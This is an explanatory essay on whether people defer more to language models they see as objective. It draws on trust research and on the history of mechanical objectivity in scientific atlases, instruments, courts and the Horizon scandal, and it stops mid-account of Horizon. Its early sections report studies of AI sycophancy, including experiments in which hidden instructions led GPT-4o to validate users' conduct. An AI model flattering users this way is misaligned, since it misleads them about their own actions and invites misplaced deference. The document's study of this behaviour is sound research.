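# Perceived mechanical objectivity of language models and its effect on user deference

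## Key terms and how deference is measured

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and they power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. People ask these chatbots questions of both fact and judgment, and some users regard the answers as more neutral than a friend's or relative's. Perceived objectivity is how unbiased a person believes a source to be, regardless of how unbiased it actually is.

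*I see ChatGPT as a wise companion or advisor*, an article on DUB, Utrecht University's news site, describes how a student named Connor Frame asked ChatGPT whether he was right or wrong in an argument with some friends. He could have asked his mother, but he expected her to tell him to forget about those friends. The reply favoured the friends, which surprised him, and he found it "eye-opening". He said that using ChatGPT for such problems is "like having an objective third party". A third party could have asked the friends what happened, though, while ChatGPT had only Frame's account. Femke van Veelen-Van Haaren, a psychologist at the university, says in the article that the chatbot gets only one person's perspective, however much the user types in.

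There are two separate questions here: whether seeing the model as an impartial machine makes people defer to it more, and whether they then defer when they shouldn't. Someone who treats ChatGPT as neutral may follow it more often and still do well if the answers are good. The impression of impartiality has a long history in mechanical objectivity, the ideal of letting a machine or fixed procedure produce the record so that no person's judgment enters it. Psychologists study a related modern idea, the machine heuristic, which is the rule of thumb that a machine is more objective, accurate or secure than a person.

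Not everyone sees language models as objective. Harrison Dupré, in *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI*, interviewed a husband whose wife had been analysing their marriage in long sessions with the chatbot. "It's only giving her back what she's putting in," he said. Researchers therefore have to measure perceived objectivity rather than assume it.

### Trust, reliance and deference

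Trust is an attitude, roughly a willingness to depend on someone or something when the outcome is uncertain. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates trust from perceived trustworthiness, which is a judgment about the system's qualities, and from trusting behaviour, such as delegating a task or changing one's mind after advice. Reliance is the behaviour of following advice, whatever the person feels about it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats overreliance as a behaviour.

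Deference, which is narrower than reliance, means adopting a source's answer in place of one's own judgment because the source gave it. Suppose Frame had reread his messages after seeing the reply, noticed that he had been rude, and apologised. He would have acted on the reply because of its reasons, which would have been equally good from any other source. If he apologised only because the judgment against him came from ChatGPT, he deferred. An experimenter can tell the two apart by keeping the wording of a reply fixed and changing the source label, which is what people are told about who or what produced the reply.

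Misplaced deference is deference to a wrong answer, or to a source that is less reliable or less independent than the user supposes. Independence matters in quarrels because deference can be misplaced even when the reply is correct. The reply may well have been right that Frame was in the wrong, but anyone who accepts such a reply as the judgment of someone who heard both sides is mistaken about its independence.

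Questionnaires about trust are an easy substitute for measuring deference, but they can overstate or understate it. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people report trusting an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk looks high. The evidence that questionnaires can understate deference is newer and more limited. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgments by similar amounts after hearing from either.

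Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found the same gap within a single experiment. They asked 801 people to imagine themselves in a quarrel and read a reply about it. Some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had generated all the replies. Participants rated the supposed AI lower, by about one point for moral trust on a scale from 0 to 7. But the label did not significantly affect how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. From the trust scores alone, a researcher would have predicted that the AI label made people less easily swayed. The experiment measured only opinions and intentions about an imaginary dispute, not behaviour in a real one.

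A trust score does not measure perceived objectivity either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, lists the items on the scale. For moral trust, participants rate whether the system is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it has integrity and goodwill. For performance trust, they rate whether it is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. None of the ten items covers whether the system takes sides, so a user could rate a chatbot highly on all of them and still think it biased in the user's favour. In the labelling experiment, the researchers measured perceived objectivity separately because they considered it closely tied to differences in how people see humans and AI systems.

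### How a language model produces an answer

A language model begins as a text predictor. Its developers train it on a huge body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. It then writes an answer one piece at a time from those probabilities. Developers then use preference training, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Ibrahim and colleagues point to evidence that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and that this training can amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the merits. The developer can also put hidden instructions before the conversation. Cheng and colleagues did this in a live-chat experiment in which every participant talked to the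 same model, GPT-4o. The instructions told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants, and as the reverse for the other half. Participants learned about the instructions only at the end.

The user's wording also affects the answer. A reporter in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) uploaded the transcript of a tense conversation with her boyfriend, looking for a neutral mediator, and got back a summary that cast her as the one doing the emotional work. Later she told ChatGPT to avoid blame, pasted in a message from him, and asked what was missing on her end. The reply addressed her part in the conflict, and she thought it was accurate.

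### Three meanings of calibration

Writers on this subject use "calibration" for three things. Instrument calibration means checking an instrument's readings against a standard and stating its error. For example, a technician puts a certified 20-kilogram weight on a scale, reads 20.3, and records an error of 0.3 kilograms. Confidence calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 in every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibrated reliance means that a user follows the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

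None of these guarantees another. A model's percentages can be accurate while its users ignore them, and a user who knows the subject can tell good answers from bad ones without any percentages.

The usual score for stated confidence is the Brier score. For each answer, take the stated probability of being right, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

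Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If it had given the same answers at 60% confidence, matching its success rate, the score would have improved to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

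Giving all ten answers the same percentage still does little to help someone decide which ones to believe. If the model had put 90% on the six right answers and 10% on the four wrong ones, the Brier score would have dropped to 0.01. The score therefore rewards both percentages that match how often the answers are right and percentages that separate right answers from wrong ones. Users need that separation to rely on the model selectively.

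### Measuring whether people follow the right answers

Most experiments on reliance use a design from research on human advice, in which a participant gives a first answer, sees advice, and gives a final answer. The first answer shows who already agreed with the advice. Suppose 70 of 100 participants end up agreeing with a chatbot, but 50 of them held that view before they saw its answer. Agreement is 70%, but only 20 of the 50 participants who started with a different answer switched. Researchers call this proportion, here 40%, the switch fraction.

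For numerical estimates they use weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, sees a chatbot's figure of 60,000, and settles on 55,000. The weight of advice is the change in their estimate divided by the gap between the advice and their first estimate, which here is 15,000 / 20,000, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and it is negative when someone moves away from the advice.

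Weight of advice measures how far people moved toward the advice, but not whether they should have. Someone who guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, is advised that it has 60,000, and settles on 55,000 has a weight of advice of 0.75. If the town really has 58,000 inhabitants, the revision cut their error from 18,000 to 3,000. If it has 42,000, the same revision raised their error from 2,000 to 13,000. To find misplaced deference, an experimenter has to include wrong answers on purpose and record how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

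A hypothetical user follows 95% of a model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes might lower both rates by 15 points, while marking the doubtful answers might lower only the rate for wrong ones. The last column of the table assumes 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the model gets 80 right, and a user who picks the other option whenever they reject the model's answer.

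| | Follows when right | Follows when wrong | Gap | User's correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 80 |
| Lowers both rates | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 71 |
| Lowers only the rate for wrong answers | 95% | 65% | 30 points | 83 |

Both interventions cut reliance on wrong answers by the same amount, so they would look equally good in a study that tested only wrong answers. But the blunt warning doesn't change the gap between reliance on right answers and reliance on wrong ones. The user becomes more suspicious of everything but no better at discrimination, meaning telling right answers from wrong ones, and ends up with nine fewer correct answers than before. On these assumptions, a uniform cut in reliance increases the number of correct answers only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

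It is also safer to report both rates than to combine them into a sum or a ratio, as Ibrahim and colleagues note some researchers do. Over the 100 questions in the table, the blunt warning leads the user to reject 12 more right answers and only 3 more wrong ones, yet dividing the first rate by the second would show a small improvement, from 1.19 to 1.23.

This test requires a known correct answer, which a quarrel between friends doesn't have. For their imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues substituted the community's verdict from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster did. That verdict is a reasonable standard for ordinary manners, though it reflects the community's own norms. Ibrahim and colleagues would instead look at outcomes, such as whether the user got what they wanted, which for personal advice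 may take days or weeks to become clear. They also doubt that comparing a user's answers before and after advice suits long conversations, where the model's suggestions can shape how the user frames the problem before there is any answer to compare.

Studies throughout this research use two measures of effect size. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores, so a d of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half that spread. Cohen's f is used for several groups and divides the spread of the group averages by the spread of individuals within the groups. For two groups of equal size, f is half of d. Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

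Cheng and colleagues preregistered their experiments and aimed for 800 participants in the live chat to detect a d of 0.1 or more. By the standard calculation, 800 people in two equal groups give an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.2, so the target looks more like an f of 0.1. The slip hardly matters for their main effects, which were much larger. But samples of this size could easily miss a small effect, so it matters more for null results, including the finding that the AI label made no significant difference to people's judgments.

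## How scientific instruments came to be trusted as objective

Scientists have long wanted their records to be accurate. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, many also began to see their own judgment as a threat to that accuracy and machines as the solution. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced this change in a paper, *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), and a book, *Objectivity* (2007).

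Daston and Galison draw most of their evidence from scientific atlases, large illustrated reference books of bones, plants, clouds, X-rays and so on. An atlas teaches newcomers what a normal specimen looks like and which features matter. Since no two specimens are alike, every atlas maker has to decide which ones to show and how much to tidy them up, and many explained their decisions in a preface. Daston and Galison read prefaces spanning three centuries and found three different ideals of a good picture.

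### Drawing the ideal specimen

Bernhard Albinus, a professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an atlas of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. For the atlas, he cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, propped it upright, and checked its posture against a thin man who stood naked beside it. To get the proportions right, Albinus put up two grids, one 4 feet from the skeleton and the other 40 feet away, and his artist copied what he saw square by square.

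Albinus chose a well-proportioned male skeleton of middle height, and where it still fell short of what he wanted, he improved it in the engravings. He wanted to show the human skeleton in general, and he regarded any actual skeleton as an approximation to it. Daston and Galison call this ideal truth-to-nature. It made the anatomist's judgment central to the atlas, because only someone who had seen many skeletons could know which features were essential and which were accidental.

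Atlas makers of this period willingly used mechanical aids. The English anatomist William Cheselden had his artists draw bones with a camera obscura, a dark box in which a lens throws an image onto a surface for tracing. In 1733 he reported that this was more accurate and took less labour. But he chose every pose himself, corrected the drawings in pencil and the copper plates with a needle, and warned readers that an atlas would suffer if the anatomist didn't take this care. More than a century passed before scientists began to think that an image was better because a machine had made it.

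### Keeping the human hand out

In the 1850s Otto Funke, a physiologist in Leipzig, published an atlas of what he saw through his microscope. He drew the yellowing around the edges and the bent corners of his specimens, although he knew the lens and the preparation had caused them. Galison, in a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, 2015), uses Funke to show how the standard had changed. Funke felt obliged to leave in faults that Albinus would have corrected.

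Scientists at first applied mechanical objectivity mainly to their illustrators, making them trace photographs or outlines on glass so that they had less room to interpret. Then the scientists began to distrust their own judgment too. An 1875 atlas of eye diseases admits that its makers' own ideas had often slipped into the pictures despite their efforts.

Photography suited this ideal because, as Daston and Galison write, "nonintervention, not verisimilitude, lay at the heart of mechanical objectivity." Early photographs lacked colour, were often blurred, and included much accidental detail, so a skilled painting could look more like the specimen. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of tissue sections in 1927, granted that drawings had many advantages but thought photographs far superior as proof. He deliberately left the frayed edges of the tissue in his plates to show the limits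 of the technique. Alexander Bruce went further in his 1901 atlas of the spinal cord and left out the lines and marks that would have helped readers find the cells.

Readers of an atlas usually couldn't compare a picture with the original specimen, so trusting a drawing meant trusting the eye and honesty of whoever drew it. A photograph seemed to remove that person, and a frayed edge left in the picture served as evidence that nobody had tidied it up. But these pictures were harder to learn from and sometimes less faithful to the specimen, so a record could be more objective in this sense and also less accurate.

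### Worthington's splashes

The book, which appeared in German as *Objektivität* (2007), opens with Arthur Worthington, a British physicist who drew splashes for almost twenty years before he managed to photograph one. From 1875 he let drops of mercury or milk fall in a dark laboratory and lit each one with a very brief electric spark. The flash left an after-image on his retina, which he drew straight away. For the next drawing he released a new drop and timed the spark a few thousandths of a second later. After thousands of drops, he could lay the drawings side by side and follow a splash from first contact to the end.

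The drawings he published were symmetrical. In one series a drop of mercury falls 76 millimetres onto a glass plate and throws out rays, which usually merge into 24 evenly arranged arms. Many of his original drawings were lopsided, but he didn't publish those. The same irregularity never occurred twice, so he regarded each one as an accident and looked for the pattern behind it, as Albinus had done with bones.

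In the spring of 1894 Worthington finally succeeded in photographing splashes, and he showed a few of the photographs at the end of a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, later printed as *The Splash of a Drop* (1895). The photographs matched the drawings in many details but were less regular. Worthington concluded that an observer's mind is filled with "an ideal splash", or "Auto-Splash", "whose perfection may never be actually realized" (quoted in The Public Domain Review's *The Splash of a Drop (1895)*). He had also watched some splashes with the naked eye while the camera photographed them. He noted one as quite regular, but the photograph showed that it wasn't. So besides choosing the tidy drawings, he had seen the splashes themselves as tidy.

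For Daston and Galison, this was one instance of a much wider change in which scientists came to see the old skill of finding the ideal form as a fault. The case is good evidence that a camera can correct a careful observer. It is weaker evidence that the camera did away with judgment, as Worthington's own description of his apparatus makes clear in *A Study of Splashes* (1908):

1. A drop rested on a small smoked glass in a completely dark room, under a camera with its lens uncovered.
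2. Worthington cut the current to two electromagnets. One released the drop and the other, at the same moment, released a metal ball outside the room.
3. The ball fell between two charged terminals and set off a spark above the liquid, which exposed the photographic plate. The spark lasted less than three-millionths of a second.
4. He then put in a new plate, raised the ball's starting point slightly so that the spark would come later, and let another drop fall.

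Each picture therefore shows a different drop. Worthington justified putting them in a series by assuming that under the same conditions the sequence of events would be "exactly repeated". But he had said earlier that the irregularities never repeated exactly, so a series of photographs was also a history he had pieced together from many splashes. The camera only stopped him from smoothing the individual pictures, and at first his readers could not be sure even of that, because he redrew the first photographs by hand for the engraver. *Photography as Science*, a paper about these experiments, likewise argues that Worthington had to convert what the apparatus recorded before it could count as knowledge.

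### Self-registering instruments

Other devices produced a record without an observer. In a kymograph, which *American Scientist* (2008) mentions in a review of the book, a stylus rests against a drum that turns at a steady speed. Changes in pressure move the stylus up or down as it draws a line. The height of the line shows the pressure, and the distance along the drum shows the time.

Étienne-Jules Marey, a French physiologist, was a leading promoter of instruments that recorded the body's activity as curves. His portable polygraph, which he described in 1878, recorded the heartbeat, the pulse in the arteries, breathing and muscle contraction. A doctor feeling a pulse can count the beats, but Marey's curve also preserved the shape of every beat, and anyone could examine it again years later. Marey thought words were often too clumsy to describe such things, and called the curves "the language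 of the phenomena themselves". He also expected plotting curves to keep scientists disciplined, because a curve that combined two unrelated quantities would be visibly incoherent.

Nineteenth-century scientists praised recording devices much as they would a good employee. As early as the 1830s, the mathematician Charles Babbage had praised machinery as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". A recording device didn't get tired or bored. Scientists who distrusted their own self-control also saw an advantage in a device that couldn't alter the record to fit a theory.

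A device doesn't need a theory to record, but someone still has to design it and decide how heavy the stylus should be, how fast the drum should turn and where on the body to attach the sensor. A heavy stylus can't keep up with a fast pulse, so it flattens every peak, whether or not anyone interferes.

### Trained judgment

X-rays led to the next change. By 1905, when the German physician Rudolf Grashey was finishing an atlas of normal X-ray images, doctors knew that X-rays didn't match what they found in dissection. Some parts of the body didn't show up on the plate, and some marks on the plate matched nothing an anatomist could find. Moving the X-ray tube slightly could make one outline disappear and another appear.

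Grashey also had to show doctors where normal anatomy ended and disease began. Albinus would have drawn one perfect specimen. Grashey was committed to unretouched images of real people, and no single person could represent everyone, so he printed many images, including some of rare but harmless variants. He compared the images of these variants to wanted posters. Doctors who had studied them would recognise an odd-looking bone as healthy, but had to make that judgement themselves.

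In their 1992 paper, Daston and Galison describe this as a transfer of judgment from the author to the reader. Their book presents it as a third ideal, trained judgment, the view that an expert's practised interpretation of a record is necessary and legitimate. In their 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings, Frederic and Erna Gibbs recommended using measurements wherever possible but thought that the most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye", which came from complete familiarity with the material. Physicists in the same period trained people to pick out unusual particle tracks in photographs by showing them many ordinary ones. According to *American Scientist*, scientists even went back to drawing by hand for some jobs, such as mapping the Moon's surface.

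Trained judgment had something in common with Albinus's truth-to-nature, but it relied on skills that ordinary students could acquire through long practice rather than on a rare genius or sage who could see the form behind appearances. This also makes it easier to test, because two trained readers can look at the same X-ray separately and compare their conclusions.

### Checking an instrument

Removing human judgment guards against bias, but an unbiased instrument can still be wrong. Scientists also trusted instruments because they had checked them for accuracy.

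The simplest checks compare the instrument with something already known. Radiologists, for example, could attach metal tags to a skeleton, X-ray it, and see how the image distorted the tags' positions. Astronomers checked one another in a similar way. To time a star's passage, they pressed a button when it crossed a wire in the telescope. Some habitually pressed early, while others waited until they were certain. Because each person's delay was fairly constant, an observatory could measure it and correct that person's times to match a standard observer's. Astronomers called this correction the personal equation.

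Worthington checked the timing of his spark by dropping a solid ball past a metre scale and photographing it at what should have been the same point each time. In three of four photographs, the ball's position agreed to within about a millimetre. In the fourth, it was 4.5 millimetres too high because the spark had fired about 1/600 of a second too early. The spark was visible in that photograph and looked larger and brighter than usual, a sign that too much charge on the terminals had made it fire early. The positions of liquid drops, which wobbled as they fell, agreed slightly less closely. Worthington therefore told his readers that the times printed beside his pictures could be off by as much as two-thousandths of a second, and admitted that he hadn't always taken every precaution.

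Early users of thermometers had no undisputed standard like the metre scale. A thermometer shows the height of a liquid in a tube, and users needed a rule for turning that height into temperature. To test the rule, they would have to compare heights with temperatures they already knew, and to know those they would need a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws).

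It was a practical problem too. Makers marked each tube at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into 100 equal parts, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce Chang's figures for three liquids under the same conditions, in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
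| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at both ends only because the makers set them that way. In between, the water thermometer reads as much as 24 degrees below the mercury one. At most one of the three liquids can expand evenly with temperature, and the table doesn't show which.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He assumed only that a body has one temperature at a time. If two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same situation, at least one of them must be wrong, and the type isn't fit to be a standard. Chang calls this requirement comparability. Regnault applied it by varying the details of construction within each type. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of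 glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled with air of different densities differed by only about 0.3°C at most.

Glass is a likely reason for the difference. A thermometer's bulb expands along with whatever is inside it, so the reading depends partly on the glass. Ordinary glass expands about a seventh as much as mercury but less than a hundredth as much as air, so the type of glass affects an air thermometer far less than a mercury one.

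Comparability can rule out an instrument but can't prove that one is accurate. If a factory printed the same faulty scale on every thermometer it sold, the thermometers would all agree and all be wrong. Regnault's result was much more informative than agreement among identical copies, because he varied things that might have mattered and the air thermometers still agreed. Even so, he didn't establish that air expands evenly, and his comparisons only went up to about 340°C, according to NYU lecture notes on a later chapter of Chang's book.

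Agreement between very different methods is harder to dismiss because they are less likely to share a fault. Chang gives the example of the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang argues that each of their methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. The air thermometer eventually gained this kind of support. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat to define temperature in a way that didn't depend on any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, experiments by Thomson and James Joule then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this definition for practical purposes.

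### Problems with the three-ideals account

The makers of supposedly untouched images knew how much they had altered them. For his 1902 atlas, the German anatomist Johannes Sobotta cut up photographs of two or three tissue samples and reassembled them into one, then told readers that this left his artist no room for subjective changes. Grashey added a few missing outlines to his X-rays, although he marked where. Selection mattered even more than retouching. *Visible Memory, Visual Method* (Mifflin, 2011) reviews the work of Kelley Wilder, a historian of photography, who found that scientists often picked a single picture from a long run of experiments to represent them all, and that most of the other pictures have since been lost or forgotten.

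Daston and Galison describe mechanical objectivity as an ideal that people pursued, and they acknowledge that no machine ever freed the atlases from judgment. But if specialists knew that images were selected and retouched, the absence of a human hand can't fully explain why they trusted their instruments. Wilder's research suggests that checking was a large part of the reason. Scientists tested each new photographic method repeatedly before relying on it, and they tried out emulsions under many combinations of lighting and development. People outside the laboratory saw the finished picture without the tests, and by 1900 American surgeons were worrying about how juries would interpret X-rays.

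Atlases are also a narrow base for a general history of objectivity. Daston and Galison chose them because they form a large, continuous body of work across many sciences. But scientists also pursued objectivity through statistics and double-blind trials, which don't depend on pictures. Other professions developed their ideals of objectivity at different times. In a later chapter on journalism, Galison finds the strongest case for dating that profession's ideal to the 1920s and 1930s, around the time mechanical objectivity was coming under pressure in science. And since specialists made atlases mainly for students and other specialists, the prefaces are poor evidence of what the general public believed about machines.

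The three ideals overlapped. Field guides to birds and flowers still show a typical member of the species, as Albinus would have wanted. Christeller was defending purely mechanical reproduction in 1927, more than twenty years after Grashey had started leaving judgment to his readers. In the 1870s Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, exposed a single photographic plate to portraits of many criminals to obtain a picture of the criminal type. He used a machine to keep the artist out, but he wanted the kind of idealised image that mechanical objectivity was supposed to rule out. Galison says that mechanical objectivity "supplemented but did not eliminate" truth-to-nature. The ideals are better understood as reasons people can have for trusting a record than as successive periods.

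### What earned instruments their authority

The histories of atlases and thermometers suggest five grounds for trusting an instrument. Few instruments had all five, and an instrument could have the first without the others.

- No visible human hand: nobody appears to have altered the record between the thing and its image. The word "visible" matters, because much of the selecting happened where readers couldn't see it.
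- Repeatability: the same instrument gives the same reading when the conditions are the same. Without this, Worthington could not have built a sequence out of separate drops.
- Agreement between instruments: instruments that differ in construction give the same reading in the same situation. The more they differ, the more their agreement is worth.
- A stated error: the maker has tested the instrument and tells users how far off its readings may be.
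- Trained readers: the people who interpret the record have learned what the instrument distorts and how much normal cases vary.

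## How courts and public offices came to rely on machine records

Officials and judges rarely test an instrument themselves, but they have to decide whether to accept its output and, if someone disputes it, who bears the burden of proof. Government offices faced a version of this problem before they had computers, when they began to make decisions by fixed rules of calculation.

### Rules for officials under suspicion

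In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgment. Officials under attack can't expect people to accept their word that a project is sound, as officials with secure standing can, so they use a standard calculation that doesn't look like anyone's opinion. This is a form of mechanical objectivity that relies on a procedure instead of a camera. In Porter's account, such rules spread as much because institutions were weak as because the rules were accurate.

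In 1853 a parliamentary committee pressed British actuaries for fixed rules that would separate sound life insurance companies from unsound ones. The actuaries had enough standing to answer that this took the judgment of an experienced professional. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes British regulation as closed, informal and paternalistic, and American regulation as open, explicit, quantitative and adversarial.

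Porter's main American case is the use of cost-benefit analysis by the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. The analyst adds up a project's expected benefits, such as flood damage avoided and cheaper shipping, and compares the total with the costs. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study all the major US river basins, and the Corps quantified some of the benefits and costs. The Flood Control Act of 1936 made the comparison compulsory, according to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), which quotes Porter's description of the act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

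In a chapter titled *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter writes that early in the century people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack the numbers, because a federal dam could undercut a utility's electricity prices and a navigable river could take freight from a railroad. Rival federal agencies also disputed the Corps's figures, and in 1950 a committee of the agencies issued a common guide to the calculations, which planners called the Green Book. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, Porter (2007) writes that engineers were practising the method before economists took it up. That order supports the thesis, since it suggests that the demand came from political conflict and the theory followed.

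The rules left much room for judgment. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and will bring benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. Analysts discount future benefits by an interest rate, because money later is worth less than money now. At 3%, the benefits are worth about $12.9 million today, so the dam passes with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.29. At 5%, they are worth about $9.1 million, and it fails with a ratio of 0.91. Someone has to choose the rate and decide which benefits to count.

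Once the Corps's method was public, a railroad could redo the calculation with another rate and show Congress the result. Before that, it had to argue against the Corps's reputation. Porter's history explains why fixed rules spread but doesn't settle whether they led to better dams. The rules made an official's number easier for an outsider to challenge, which isn't true of every machine.

### Photographs as illustration or proof

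Scientists prized photographs because, as Daston and Galison put it, the camera "apparently eliminated human agency". American judges were less sure. In *The Image of Truth* (1998), the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin traced their disagreements about photographs in nineteenth-century courts.

Some judges regarded a photograph as a record made by nature. In *Franklin v. State* (1882), the Georgia Supreme Court approved the use of a photograph of a murder victim's throat wound and wrote that it could not conceive of "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". Others pointed out that a photographer chose the angle, lens and lighting, and could fake a picture. In 1869 New York prosecutors had accused William Mumler of fraud for selling portraits in which a dead relative's ghost appeared beside the sitter. Photographers described several ways of making such a ghost. The judge suspected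 trickery but let Mumler go because the prosecution hadn't proved how he did it.

Judges compromised by treating photographs like maps and diagrams. A lawyer who wanted to show the jury a photograph had to find a witness who had seen the scene and would swear that the photograph was a fair likeness. In theory the photograph only illustrated the witness's testimony, and the other side could cross-examine the witness about it. Mnookin argues that this approach understated the power of photographs, which jurors could easily take as proof in their own right.

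A bank's security camera may record a robbery that no available witness saw, so nobody can confirm from memory that the picture is accurate. During the twentieth century, American courts increasingly accepted such pictures as evidence in themselves, under what lawyers call the silent witness theory. The party offering the picture has to show that the camera and the handling of the film were reliable. The court therefore hears from someone who can explain the process instead of someone who saw the event, and cross-examination is useful only if that person knows how the process can go wrong.

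### The lie detector

James Frye was on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., and had withdrawn an earlier confession. His lawyers wanted to call William Marston, a psychologist who had repeatedly measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him. Marston believed that lying raised blood pressure in a recognisable way, and had concluded that Frye was telling the truth when he denied the killing. The trial judge refused to let the jury hear Marston's testimony, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

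In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeal court upheld the refusal to admit Marston's blood-pressure test for lying. It ruled that the principle behind a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that Marston's test had not met this standard. The side offering the machine's result therefore bore the whole burden of justifying it. Frye had to show that specialists accepted the step from blood pressure to lying, as well as that the cuff measured blood pressure correctly, which was hardly in doubt.

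In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on lie detector evidence in military trials. Four of the nine justices gave as one reason the risk that jurors would defer too much to a lie detector examiner's opinion, though they were assuming that jurors would react this way. The other five declined to join that part of the opinion.

Part of a jury's job is to decide whom to believe. A lie detector is meant to help answer the same question, so judges had a reason to scrutinise it that they didn't have with a cash register. Computer records looked to many lawyers like cash register records on a much larger scale.

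### The computer presumption in England and Wales

From 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer document had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act. The document was inadmissible unless the side using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been "operating properly" or any fault hadn't affected the contents. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the test.

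In practice this requirement was often easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted the evidence of a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked, and held that section 69 didn't normally require a computer expert. Such a witness can report that the tills seemed to work, but would probably not notice a programming fault that produced plausible totals.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. It thought that most computer errors were either easy to spot or the result of bad data entry, and that proving the reliability of increasingly complex systems was becoming impractical. Parliament repealed the section, and from 2000 the courts instead applied a common-law presumption, developed by judges, that a computer was operating correctly. The presumption is rebuttable,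 so if someone shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on the record has to prove that it was working.

Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were mistaken from the start. The Commission's first point was certainly a weak basis for them, because a wrong total can look exactly like a correct one, whereas a crash is easy to spot.

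### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu's British subsidiary ICL. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most local branches, recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash in Horizon. At the end of each accounting period, it displayed how much cash and stock the branch should have. If a subpostmaster counted less than that, the Post Office demanded the difference.

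A fault at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how the Horizon software could create a debt. A subpostmaster was recording the delivery of £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet. The screen didn't move on after she pressed Enter, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. The accounts were £24,000 short although no money was missing. Fujitsu searched its data and found 112 similar duplications over about five years. On the screen, this kind of shortfall looked the same as one caused by theft or careless counting.

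Subpostmasters who disputed a figure still had to confirm the accounts before they could start the next accounting period, and some who couldn't pay the shortfall confirmed cash that they didn't have. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting even where nobody could show that they had taken any money. In England and Wales the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

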